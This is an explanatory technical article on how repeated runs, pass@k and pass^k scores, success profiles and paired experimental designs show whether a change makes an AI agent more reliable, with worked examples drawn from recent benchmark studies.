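# Measuring how much a reliability improvement raises an AI system's capability

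## Reliability, ability and the headline score

Developers and researchers usually judge an AI system by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt right or wrong. They report the result as a single number, the headline score, which people use to compare systems and track progress between releases. Some changes to a system mostly make it more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time. If a customer-service system used to process a certain refund correctly in 14 of 20 attempts and now does so in 19, it has become more useful and, for some purposes, more capable. Its headline score may rise by a similar amount, rise only slightly, or stay the same. Comparing scores from before and after the change is therefore a poor way to measure what it adds, at least until one knows what the score counts.

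### Runs, success probabilities and three scores

Most of the systems discussed here are agents. An agent is a language model together with its scaffold (sometimes called a harness), meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model look up a record, edit a file or issue a payment. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and it ends in success or failure.

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, because the model picks its words partly at random and one early difference can change the rest of the run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) set this randomness to zero wherever the model allowed and still found that agents often fail to repeat a success. The paper attributes the remaining variation to factors such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the servers.

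The usual approach is to give each task a success probability p, the chance that a given agent succeeds in one run. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that p is a fixed but generally unknown number. Repeating the task can change the outcome but not p. They also define p as depending on the agent and the marking rule as well as the task, so a new prompt or a stricter marker can change p for the same task.

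Evaluators build three scores from these probabilities. Pass@1 is the average of p over all tasks, which is the expected success rate when each task is run once. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks. It suits work like code generation, where tests can identify a correct program among several attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k runs succeed, also averaged over tasks. When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal pass@1.

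The chance of at least one success and the chance of success every time diverge quickly as the number of runs grows. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, take an agent that rebooks a flight correctly with p = 0.7. Three failures in a row have probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so a traveller who can try three times has a 97.3% chance of at least one success. An airline that needs the same agent to rebook three customers correctly has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% chance of getting all three right.

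The multiplication assumes that runs do not influence each other. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that in practice they often do. Files left over from earlier runs are one cause, so El Filali and Bedar recommend starting every run from a clean state.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the scores can be on current systems. The researchers ran 18 models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. They counted a run as a success only if the records ended up in the right state with no unwanted changes. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by nine points on pass@1 (66.5% to 57.4%) and by thirty points on pass^20 (47.5% to 17.6%). The wider gap can't be predicted from pass@1 alone, because pass@1 depends only on the average of p and not on how success is spread across the tasks.

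The same data suggest a working distinction between raw ability and reliability, which people often combine when they talk about "capability". Raw ability is the set of tasks an agent solves at least once in a stated number of runs. Reliability is how consistently it solves those tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in twenty runs but only 10.9% of them every time. By these definitions it has high ability and low reliability, though researchers dispute whether one lucky success in twenty should count as ability.

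### Changes that make success more dependable

A modification is any change to the model or scaffold whose effect someone wants to measure. Several common modifications work mainly by making success more repeatable.

With voting, the agent produces several answers and submits the most common one. On a yes-or-no question with p = 0.7, a majority of three independent answers is right 78.4% of the time. Checking and retrying can do better. If the agent could test its work perfectly and start afresh up to twice, it would complete the 0.7 task 97.3% of the time, so the old agent's pass@3 would become the new agent's pass@1. Real checks are imperfect, but they have many errors to catch. Li and colleagues classed 79.9% of failures, averaged over models, as tool-use errors, in which the agent did not recover from a failed lookup or an error message and sometimes carried on as if the step had worked.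 Both methods use extra computation and make the word "attempt" ambiguous. Here, the inner attempts are part of one run of the modified agent, and p is the probability that its final result is correct.

Clearer instructions remove ambiguities that an agent would misinterpret in some runs. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models do worse when someone rephrases the request. Memory management keeps the facts an agent needs available during a long task. El Filali and Bedar describe models in text-adventure games that confidently claim to hold an item they dropped hundreds of turns earlier. Better record-keeping in the scaffold might prevent such errors.

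The last kind changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a developer has the model attempt tasks whose results a program can check and then adjusts the model so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B this way and raised its pass@1 on their benchmark from 51.7% to 60.8%.

### When a headline score stays still

If a modification raises p on some tasks of a benchmark and lowers it on none, the true pass@1 must rise, because pass@1 is the plain average of p across the tasks. For example, if p goes from 0.7 to 0.9 on ten tasks out of a hundred and stays the same on the rest, pass@1 rises by two percentage points. A report that a modification made an agent more reliable across the board but did not change its benchmark score therefore needs an explanation. If the tasks and the marking were the same before and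 after, there are five possible explanations.

A headline score that counts the best of several runs may barely change when reliability improves. If the success rate on a task rises from 0.7 to 0.9, pass@3 (at least one of three runs succeeds) rises only from 97.3% to 99.9%, while pass^3 (all three succeed) more than doubles, from 34.3% to 72.9%. Milletarì and Kundu found this pattern in the Qwen model just mentioned. Training clearly raised its pass@1, but the trained and original versions no longer differed significantly at pass@5 and were almost indistinguishable at pass@20. They interpret this to mean that training mostly made the model better at tasks it could already solve. That seems right, although a few newly solvable tasks would also be hard to detect in a score so close to its maximum.

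Scores on a benchmark of short tasks may already be too close to 100% to rise much. An agent that improves from 98% to 99.5% gains only 1.5 percentage points, but it fails a quarter as often, and its chance of completing fifty such tasks in a row rises from 36% to 78%. El Filali and Bedar note that once a system passes everything on a benchmark, the benchmark can still show that a change broke something but no longer that a change helped.

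Some scores depend only on where success crosses 50%. The best known is the time horizon of METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes it as the task duration at which a model's pass@1 drops to one half. If an agent's success rate on ten-minute tasks rises from 85% to 97% but it still completes two-hour tasks half the time, its time horizon stays at two hours. Similarly, if a task counts as solved when most runs succeed, raising its success rate from 70% to 95% doesn't change the score.

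Losses on some tasks may also cancel gains on others. Taking the majority of three answers raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.784 on some yes-or-no questions but lowers it from 0.3 to 0.216 on others, so the score on a benchmark with equal numbers of each stays at 50%. Unlike in the other cases, the average has not improved here, but the score still hides gains on particular tasks, which may be the ones somebody cares about. Real modifications also seem to raise success rates on some tasks and lower them on others. Among the 98 retail tasks that Milletarì and Kundu compared before and after training, the observed success rate rose on 45, fell on 16 and stayed the same on 37, for a net gain of 3.9 points. Most of these changes could be chance, since only ten were distinguishable from zero at the 95% level.

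Finally, the measurement may be too noisy to detect a small gain. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) ran each agent three times on 284 software-engineering tasks, and their best result still had a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way. A true gain of two points could easily have shown up as zero or as a loss.

Their results also show that a headline score can rise with almost no gain in reliability. When they moved GPT-5.4 from a minimal scaffold to the one its developer supplies, pass@1, the chance of success on a single try, rose from 38.0% to 43.5%. Pass^3, the chance of success on all three of three runs, rose only from 28.9% to 29.2%. On balance, the extra successes came on tasks that the agent still failed at least once in three runs, so the new scaffold offered almost nothing to someone who needed the same task done right every time.

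### A narrow and a wide sense of reliability

Researchers in this field use "reliability" in two senses. The narrow sense is getting the same result each time the same task is run. The wide sense comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and Rabanser and colleagues divide it into four parts. Consistency is roughly the narrow sense, extended to the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool times out, a database returns its fields in another order, or the user phrases the request differently. Predictability is whether people can tell from the agent's stated confidence when it is about to fail. Safety is how often the agent violates its constraints and how much harm results, and they limit it to the consequences of failed or rule-breaking work.

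Reliability in the wide sense includes differences that no count of successes can show. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Marking each run pass or fail would not distinguish them, even over a thousand runs of the benchmark.

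Here "reliability" on its own has the narrow sense, restricted to consistent success. The restriction is needed because an agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent and gets a perfect score for that task on the outcome-consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues, but nobody would call it reliable at the task. This definition doesn't count changes that only make failures milder or easier to foresee, but it requires only repeated runs and a pass-or-fail mark, and it connects directly to p. The wide measures aim to be independent of accuracy. *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same project by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, distinguishes how often an agent fails from what its failures are like. Under that usage, raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 on every task is primarily a gain in accuracy, whereas in the narrow sense it is a gain in reliability, so the same experiment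 can seem a success or a disappointment depending on the definition.

### Who needs the number

To choose between modifications, developers need to know how much each one raises capability, because the costs differ widely. Voting multiplies the cost of every run, training is a large one-time expense, and rewriting a prompt is nearly free. El Filali and Bedar argue that good evaluation turns each change to a system into a testable experiment. If the score used in that test is already at its maximum, it cannot rise, and the team will reject changes that work.

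Reliability affects which tasks users can hand over to an agent. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its output before it takes effect, but still be unacceptable working alone. In their plain-language account, they suggest that unattended, high-stakes work needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being an issue. That range is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the best average on the business tasks of Li and colleagues, 66.5%, is far below it.

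El Filali and Bedar quote a definition from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, under which tests for dangerous capabilities should give early warning before a model reaches them. A cautious evaluator might therefore count a harmful task as within reach if any of ten runs succeeds. At p = 0.3, at least one run succeeds 97% of the time. If a later modification lifts p to 0.9, the evaluator's score rises by only about three percentage points, while the chance of success for a person who gets only one try rises from 30% to 90%.

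## How success is spread across tasks

Pass@1 is an average, so very different patterns of success can produce the same score. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models on one set of problems. Model A solves every problem half of the time, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Over three runs per problem, model A would on average solve 87.5% of the problems at least once and 12.5% every time, while model B would solve the same 50% every time. Changing model A into model B would leave pass@1 unchanged but quadruple pass^3, the share of problems solved in all three runs.

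### The success profile

An agent's success profile is the distribution of its success probabilities p over the tasks of a benchmark. Model A's profile has a single spike at 0.5, and model B's has spikes at 0 and 1. The profile depends on the tasks as much as on the agent. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent with p = 0.2 on three-quarters of the tasks and p = 0.8 on the rest, for an average of 0.35. Adding more of the easier tasks would raise that average without any change in the agent, so a before-and-after comparison must use the same tasks.

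The profile determines how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and how much from chance. If pass@1 is μ, a single pass-or-fail result on a randomly chosen task has variance μ(1 − μ). *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) splits this into the variance of p between tasks and the average of p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is within a task. At μ = 0.5 the total is 0.25, all of it within tasks for model A and between tasks for model B. When a modification makes outcomes more repeatable without changing pass@1, the within-task part shrinks and the between-task part grows by the same amount.

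Two runs of each task are enough to estimate the split, because two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Two runs also tie the three scores together. On a single task, pass@2 is 2p − p² and pass^2 is p², so they add up to 2p. Averaging over tasks gives

pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × pass@1.

With pass@1 fixed, every point that a modification adds to pass^2 therefore lowers pass@2 by one point. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, state this identity for questions asked in several wordings. They also divide pass^2 by pass@1 to get the probability that a success is repeated on the next try, which is 50% for model A and 100% for model B.

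### Estimating the scores from repeated runs

Because p is unknown, evaluators run a task n times, count c successes, and estimate the scores from those two numbers. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and count it as zero when k is larger than n. For any k up to n, the standard estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

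Milletarì and Kundu credit the pass@k formula to work on code generation by Chen and colleagues in 2021 and the pass^k formula to *τ-bench*. The pass@k formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs, chosen from the n runs, that contain at least one success, and the pass^k formula gives the share in which every run succeeded. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they equal the true value on average over many repetitions of the experiment.

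Putting the observed success rate c/n in place of p and raising it to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because this in effect draws the k runs with replacement and can count the same successful run more than once. For a system that processed a refund correctly in 14 of 20 attempts, this shortcut gives a pass^3 of 0.7³ = 34.3%, while the unbiased formula gives 364/1,140 = 31.9%. For pass@3, the shortcut is too low, giving 97.3% where the unbiased formula gives 98.2%.

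The gap becomes large when k is close to n. If an agent succeeds in 19 of 20 runs, the shortcut gives a pass^20 of 35.8%, while the unbiased formula gives zero, as it does whenever c is smaller than k. Li and colleagues point out that the unbiased formula therefore does little to distinguish models on difficult tasks with few successes. Neither estimate is very informative about a single task, and measuring the chance of twenty successes in a row on each task takes many more than twenty runs per task.

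Perfect and zero scores need similar caution. An agent with p = 0.9 has a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 of 20 runs, and one with p = 0.05 has a 36% chance of failing in all 20. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual formula for the standard error gives exactly zero for such scores, which makes the least certain conclusions look certain. They also note that tasks with identical p can show different success rates after a limited number of runs, so an observed profile tends to look more spread out than the true one.

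Evaluators also have to calculate each score task by task before averaging. For model B, cubing the overall success rate of 50% would give a pass^3 of 12.5%, but the true figure is 50%.

### What voting does to a profile

Majority voting can change the shape of the profile without changing pass@1, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions, with p = 0.7 on half of them and p = 0.3 on the other half. A modified version draws five independent answers to each question and submits the majority. The chance that three, four or five of the answers are right is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837 on the easier questions and 0.163 on the harder ones, so pass@1 stays at 0.5.

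| | One answer | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| p on the easier half | 0.700 | 0.837 |
| p on the harder half | 0.300 | 0.163 |
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass^3 | 18.5% | 29.5% |
| Pass@3 | 81.5% | 70.5% |

Pass^3 is the average of the cubed success rates, (0.343 + 0.027) / 2 before the change and (0.586 + 0.004) / 2 after it. It rises by eleven points and pass@3 falls by eleven, while pass@1 stays the same. The two changes are equal only because the two halves' success rates are symmetric around 0.5. With more votes, the profile would approach model B's, with half of the questions always answered correctly and half always answered incorrectly.

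The fall in pass@3 may not be a real loss. Flipping a coin on yes-or-no questions earns a pass@3 of 87.5%, which is better than either version of the agent. When a question has few possible answers, pass@k mostly measures how varied a system's answers are. Dragoi and colleagues tested a Qwen model on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers between them. Even before they trained it further on such problems, the model got every one right at least once in 8,192 tries, which they attribute to guessing. A fall in pass@3 would mean more on a task such as fixing a program, where blind guesses almost never succeed.

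How much voting helps on average depends on the whole profile. Voting helps an agent that has p = 0.7 on every yes-or-no question, but not one that is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, although both have a pass@1 of 70%. Liu derives a test that needs only two answers per question. If "one right, one wrong" is more than twice as common as "both wrong", a majority vote of three must raise the average, whatever the rest of the profile looks like. In the example in the table, those shares are 42% and 29%, so the test does not guarantee a gain, and there is none. Liu also found a pair of models in which the one that was less accurate on single answers was more accurate after voting.

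Experiments show the same redistribution on questions with more than two possible answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting on 198 hard science problems with two small models. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for a Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for a Llama model. But voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because accuracy improved greatly on a few problems, by up to 70 points. Such gains are possible because the most common answer can be right even when p is below 0.5, as long as the wrong answers are scattered.

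The losses tend to fall on the hardest questions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that on questions GPT-4.1-nano answered correctly about 13% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by nine points. Voting helped overall in that experiment only because most of the questions were easy. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) had already shown that the mix matters by combining easy questions (p = 0.85) with hard ones (p = 0.1). As votes were added, accuracy rose steadily when 60% of the questions were easy, but fell at first and then recovered when 40% were.

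### The reliability curve

A profile can be drawn as a curve that shows, for each threshold between 0 and 1, the share of tasks on which p is at or above that threshold. Faghih and colleagues call this the reliability curve. Dragoi and colleagues had earlier defined the same quantity as Cover@τ, where τ is the threshold. The curve starts at 100%, since every p is at least 0, and never rises as the threshold increases.

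The area under the curve equals pass@1. A task with p = 0.7 counts towards the curve at every threshold up to 0.7, so it contributes a strip of width 0.7. Averaging the strips over all tasks gives the average of p. In the voting example, the curve for single answers stays at 100% up to a threshold of 0.3 and at 50% from there to 0.7, so the area is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. After voting, the curve drops at 0.163 and 0.837 instead, and the area is still 0.5.

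Pass@k and pass^k are both weighted averages of the curve's height, but with different weights. Dragoi and colleagues prove this for pass@k, where the weight at threshold τ is k(1 − τ)^(k−1). The same argument works for pass^k, with weight kτ^(k−1). When k = 1, both weights are constant, so both metrics equal the area under the curve. When k = 3, 87.5% of the weight is on thresholds below one half for pass@3 and above one half for pass^3.

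If two agents have equal mean success and their reliability curves cross exactly once, the agent with more tasks near certainty does at least as well on pass^k for every k, and no better on pass@k for any k. Its curve is lower at low thresholds and higher at high ones. Because the areas under the two curves are equal, it gains exactly as much area above the crossing as it loses below it. Pass^k gives every threshold above the crossing at least as much weight as any threshold below it, so the gain counts for at least as much as the loss. Pass@k weights the thresholds the other way round. Faghih and colleagues prove this result and use it to explain why two models with equal averages can swap ranks.

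The voting example fits the result because the old curve is higher between thresholds of 0.163 and 0.3, and the new one is higher between 0.7 and 0.837. If the means differ or the curves cross more than once, the ranking can depend on k and must be checked case by case. But if one agent's curve is never below the other's, that agent does at least as well on all three scores.

Dragoi and colleagues found a likely crossing when they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several reinforcement-learning algorithms and tested it on unfamiliar maths problems. The GRPO and GSPO models had almost the same pass@1, at 17.9% and 18.0%. The GRPO model reached a success rate of at least 0.2 on more problems (22.7% against 20.3%), while the GSPO model reached at least 0.8 on more (15.4% against 12.0%).

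There are similar signs among agents. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran two coding models on the same minimal scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on pass@1 (38.9% to 38.0%) and slightly lower on pass^3 (27.1% to 28.9%), though the pass@1 difference is well within the margin of error. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared scaffolds by running each of 300 question-answering tasks 128 times. The scaffold with the best pass@1 was not the one that solved the most tasks at least once, although the two scores were broadly correlated.

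### Near-tied models and model changes

Faghih and colleagues made the broadest study of profiles so far, but they varied the wording of each question, whereas most evaluators repeat the same prompt. They used six benchmarks covering factual knowledge, truthfulness, school and competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and correct use of software tools. A language model rewrote each question in different styles and sentence structures. They dropped rewrites that were too close to the original and kept only those that other models judged equivalent in meaning. People who checked 1,072 pairs of questions and rewrites agreed with about 97% to 98% of these decisions.

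Each question kept at least five wordings, with a median of seven to ten depending on the benchmark. Between 18 and 21 models answered every wording once, with sampling randomness turned off for the main results. The share of wordings a model answered correctly replaces p, so "all five succeed" here means that the model succeeded on five different wordings.

On five of the benchmarks, 118 pairs of models had average success rates within two points of each other. The researchers left out SimpleQA, a set of factual questions so hard that most models failed most of them in every wording. In 53% of these pairs, one model was better when one success in five wordings was enough, and the other was better when all five had to succeed. The widest split was between Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Their averages were within 0.1 points of each other,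 but Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead when all five had to succeed and 9.3 points behind when one success was enough.

The 53% figure overstates the importance of reversals, because selecting near-tied pairs makes them likely, including tiny ones. When two models have exactly the same average, the identity for two tries guarantees that any lead on pass^2 comes with an equal deficit on pass@2. Both gaps were larger than two points in 11 of the 118 pairs, and in eight of those the researchers could rule out chance for both gaps. Ten of the 11 pairs had curves that crossed exactly once. Large reversals are therefore uncommon among near-tied models, but an evaluator cannot detect them from the average alone.

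In the second part of the study, the researchers compared profiles before and after 119 model changes, each on one benchmark. The changes were 48 moves to a larger model of the same family, 30 switches to a built-in thinking mode, 21 prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and 20 automatic prompt optimizations. In 19 cases, accuracy on the original wordings changed by at most one point, but the success rate still changed on a median of 18% of the questions, and in one case on 74%.

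Some of this movement is noise. When the researchers reran four models on the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K without changing anything, the estimated success rate shifted on 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions, because the servers don't always reproduce the same text. It rose about as often as it fell. Turning on thinking in the Qwen3 models shifted the rate on 27% of the GSM8K questions, raising it on 20% and lowering it on 7%, which is a larger and more lopsided change than the noise.

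On MMLU, the same thinking mode had a very different effect. Averaged over six sizes of Qwen3, accuracy fell by only 3.0 points, from 70.1% to 67.1%. The reliable share, meaning the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every wording, fell by 10.9 points (calculated before rounding), from 51.6% to 40.6%. The share answered correctly in at least one wording rose from 86.3% to 89.5%. Thinking mode therefore spread success over more questions but made it less consistent across wordings. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose by 6.2 points while the reliable share fell by 4.4, so a comparison of accuracy alone would have made the change look like an improvement.

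### Rewording a question and rerunning it

Repeated runs of one prompt show how much the outcome varies by chance. Rewording the prompt also shows how much the phrasing matters. A model might always answer a question correctly in half of its possible wordings and always incorrectly in the rest. Rerunning any one wording would suggest that the model is perfectly consistent, but users who each phrased the question in their own way would see it fail half of the time.

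Faghih and colleagues compared the effects of rewording and repeating questions in a smaller experiment with four models and about 400 questions from three benchmarks. Each model answered seven wordings of every question five times, with sampling randomness turned on. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed in correctness more often across wordings than across repeats of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings. In the one exception, the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so correctness could hardly vary.

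Spreading five tries over five wordings, instead of repeating one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance that all five tries succeed by 0.5 to 11.3 points. The direction of both effects follows from arithmetic. If the chance of success, p, differs between wordings, the average of p⁵ is always higher than the fifth power of the average p, so repeating a single wording makes long runs of success look more likely than they are for people who rephrase. The experiment measured the size of the effect, which on some benchmarks is as large as the gaps between competing models.

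A modification can therefore improve one kind of consistency without changing the other. Reducing sampling randomness makes reruns more alike but doesn't help a user whose phrasing the model misreads every time. When reliability is used in the narrow sense of consistency across repeated runs, the wording is part of the task, and consistency across wordings falls under what Rabanser and colleagues call robustness. The mathematics of profiles is the same for both, but numbers measured for one can't be used for the other.

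Labels such as "reliable" also depend on how many wordings the researchers tested. A question with a true success rate of 0.9 across wordings has a 48% chance of passing all seven tests and looking perfectly reliable. Testing more wordings can only move questions out of the "always right" and "always wrong" groups, so Faghih and colleagues describe their count of questions with mixed results as a lower bound. For the same reason, shares of reliable questions from benchmarks with different numbers of wordings aren't strictly comparable.

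Some errors have the opposite effect. If 2% to 3% of the rewordings changed the meaning of a question, and these were spread evenly, then between an eighth and a fifth of the questions with seven rewordings would have at least one faulty rewording. A model could lose its "reliable" label on a question because of that rewording. All models got the same wordings, so this should distort comparisons between models less than absolute levels. The wordings came from a single language model, and the researchers acknowledge that these only approximate how real users phrase requests.

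The unbiased pass^k formula avoids part of the problem because it requires the same number of successes however many wordings are tested. With five successes required, thinking mode still lowers the Qwen3 average on MMLU from 54.7% to 44.9%, a drop nearly as large as the one in the reliable share.

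## Detecting a change with repeated runs

An agent might process a refund correctly in 14 of 20 runs before a modification and in 19 of 20 after it. If the modification had no effect, chance alone would still divide the seven failures at least this unevenly between the two versions about 9% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Most modifications have smaller effects, so evaluators usually need many tasks as well as repeated runs to detect them.

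### The paired design

The evaluator first fixes everything except the modification, including the tasks, the marking rule, the computing budget for each run and the number of runs. The number of runs is fixed in advance because someone who keeps adding runs until the difference looks significant will too often find one by luck. The old and new versions then each attempt every task n times. Each run starts from a clean state, and the evaluator mixes the two versions' runs in random order so that a slow server or a broken tool affects both.

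For each task, the evaluator subtracts the old success rate from the new one. If the agent succeeded in 6 of 10 runs before the change and 9 of 10 after it, the difference for that task is +0.3. The average of these differences over all tasks is the estimated gain in pass@1.

The same method works for pass^k, again task by task. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact sampling error of pass^k. With 20 runs of a task at p = 0.7, their formula gives a standard error of 15 points for pass^3, against 10 points for the plain success rate. But when p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, pass^3 rises by 39 points and the success rate by 20, so the change is about as easy to detect with either measure.

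### Two sources of variance

Suppose the modification changes the success probability on a task from p to q. A single result has variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. The two versions run separately, so the difference between their averages on one task has variance [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/n. Averaging over M tasks divides the variance by M, so chance variation between runs contributes v/(nM) to the variance of the estimated gain, where v is the average of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) over the tasks.

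That is the only source of error if the question is whether the agent improved on these particular tasks. If the question is about a wider population of similar tasks, the choice of tasks matters too. The true change q − p differs from task to task, and another sample of tasks would have had a different average. If the true changes have variance τ² across tasks, this adds τ²/M:

variance of the estimated gain = (τ² + v/n) / M.

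*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula of this form for comparing two models. More runs per task shrink only the v/n part, while more tasks shrink both parts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, likewise separates "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the population of questions they come from.

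If p stays near 0.5 on every task, v is about 0.5. With 100 tasks and one run per task, the standard error of the difference is then √(0.5/100), or 7.1 points. With ten runs per task, it falls to 2.2 points for that fixed set of tasks. The last column of the table adds the second source, assuming that the true changes have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks.

| Tasks × runs per version | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for the wider population |
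|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 7.1 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 × 10 | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 × 100 | 0.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 2.2 points | 2.3 points |

With a budget of 1,000 runs per version, running 1,000 tasks once each is therefore better for a claim about tasks in general. But evaluators cannot use single runs to separate v from τ² or to see how p is spread across tasks, and good tasks take a lot of work to write, so they usually compromise by running fewer tasks several times each.

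To estimate the error for the wider population, the evaluator divides the standard deviation of the M observed differences by √M, which covers both sources automatically. To estimate the error for the fixed set, the evaluator sums r(1 − r)/(n − 1) over all tasks and both versions, where r is the observed success rate, then takes the square root and divides by M.

Pairing helps because hard tasks tend to be hard for both versions, and subtracting task by task removes that shared difficulty. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 104 banking tasks before and after training. It scored 47.9% before and 62.4% after, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. Treating the scores as unrelated samples would give the difference a standard error of 4.5 points, but they report a paired error of 1.2 points on the 14.5-point gain. That error is so small that it probably covers only chance variation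 between runs. If so, it applies to these 104 tasks and not to banking requests in general.

The opposite mistake is to count every run as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got a standard error of 7.3 points when they grouped the runs by task, but 2.5 points when they pooled all 400 results. The pooled error keeps shrinking with more runs, even though the evaluation still covers only 20 tasks.

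How much repetition helps depends on the relative size of the two sources. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference that the experiment can dependably detect from about 13 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, once results are paired, chance variation between answers is usually the larger source of noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces the required gap to 8 points, and averaging answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

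### How much agents vary from run to run

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests to check the fixes. The study combined three open models with two scaffolds and two settings of sampling randomness, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the whole set, for 60,000 runs in all.

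The best and worst of ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between evaluations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two evaluations of an unchanged agent would differ by about 1.7 points on average, so a gain of two or three points between single evaluations is weak evidence. The agents in the study averaged between 16% and 64%. Strong agents should vary less, because an agent that averages 95% on 500 tasks can't have a standard deviation above 1.0 point.

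Small early differences were enough to change the outcome. In two runs of one task with sampling randomness turned off, a Qwen model wrote the same first 93 tokens (pieces of words). In one run it then wrote "Let me search", looked in a single file, and put its change in the wrong place. In the other it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

Turning off sampling randomness can also change the agent without making its scores steadier. The DeepSWE model's score on the simpler scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with randomness off, while the standard deviation stayed at 1.0 point. Miller had already advised against lowering randomness just to get steadier scores, because the evaluator would then be measuring a system that nobody plans to use.

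To plan an experiment, an evaluator chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms when nothing has changed (the significance level, usually 5%) and a chance of detecting a real change of a given size (the power, usually 80%). If σ is the standard deviation between evaluations and Δ is the change to be detected, Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of evaluations per version as

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²,

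where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. With σ at 1.5 points, a two-point gain takes nine evaluations of each version and a one-point gain takes 36, which is 18,000 runs per version on this benchmark. These numbers apply to the fixed 500 tasks, so a claim about software issues in general would need further allowance for the choice of tasks.

Choosing which evaluation to report after seeing the results can make a system appear to improve when it hasn't. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against selecting the best run. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten evaluations is on average 2.3 points above the true mean, which is about the size of many reported improvements.

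### Changes on individual tasks

With repeated runs, an evaluator can also look for changes on single tasks, which the average may hide. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two pairs of small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Cacioli classified the change on each question with a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether an individual patient has improved. The method counts a change as reliable if it is more than 1.96 times its estimated standard error.

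By this count, Qwen's success rate rose on 15.3% of the questions and fell on 12.7%, while Llama's rose on 11.0% and fell on 10.3%. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics but improved in the other three subjects, and Qwen 3 got worse only at law. Someone who upgraded because of the better average could have ended up with a worse model for their own work.

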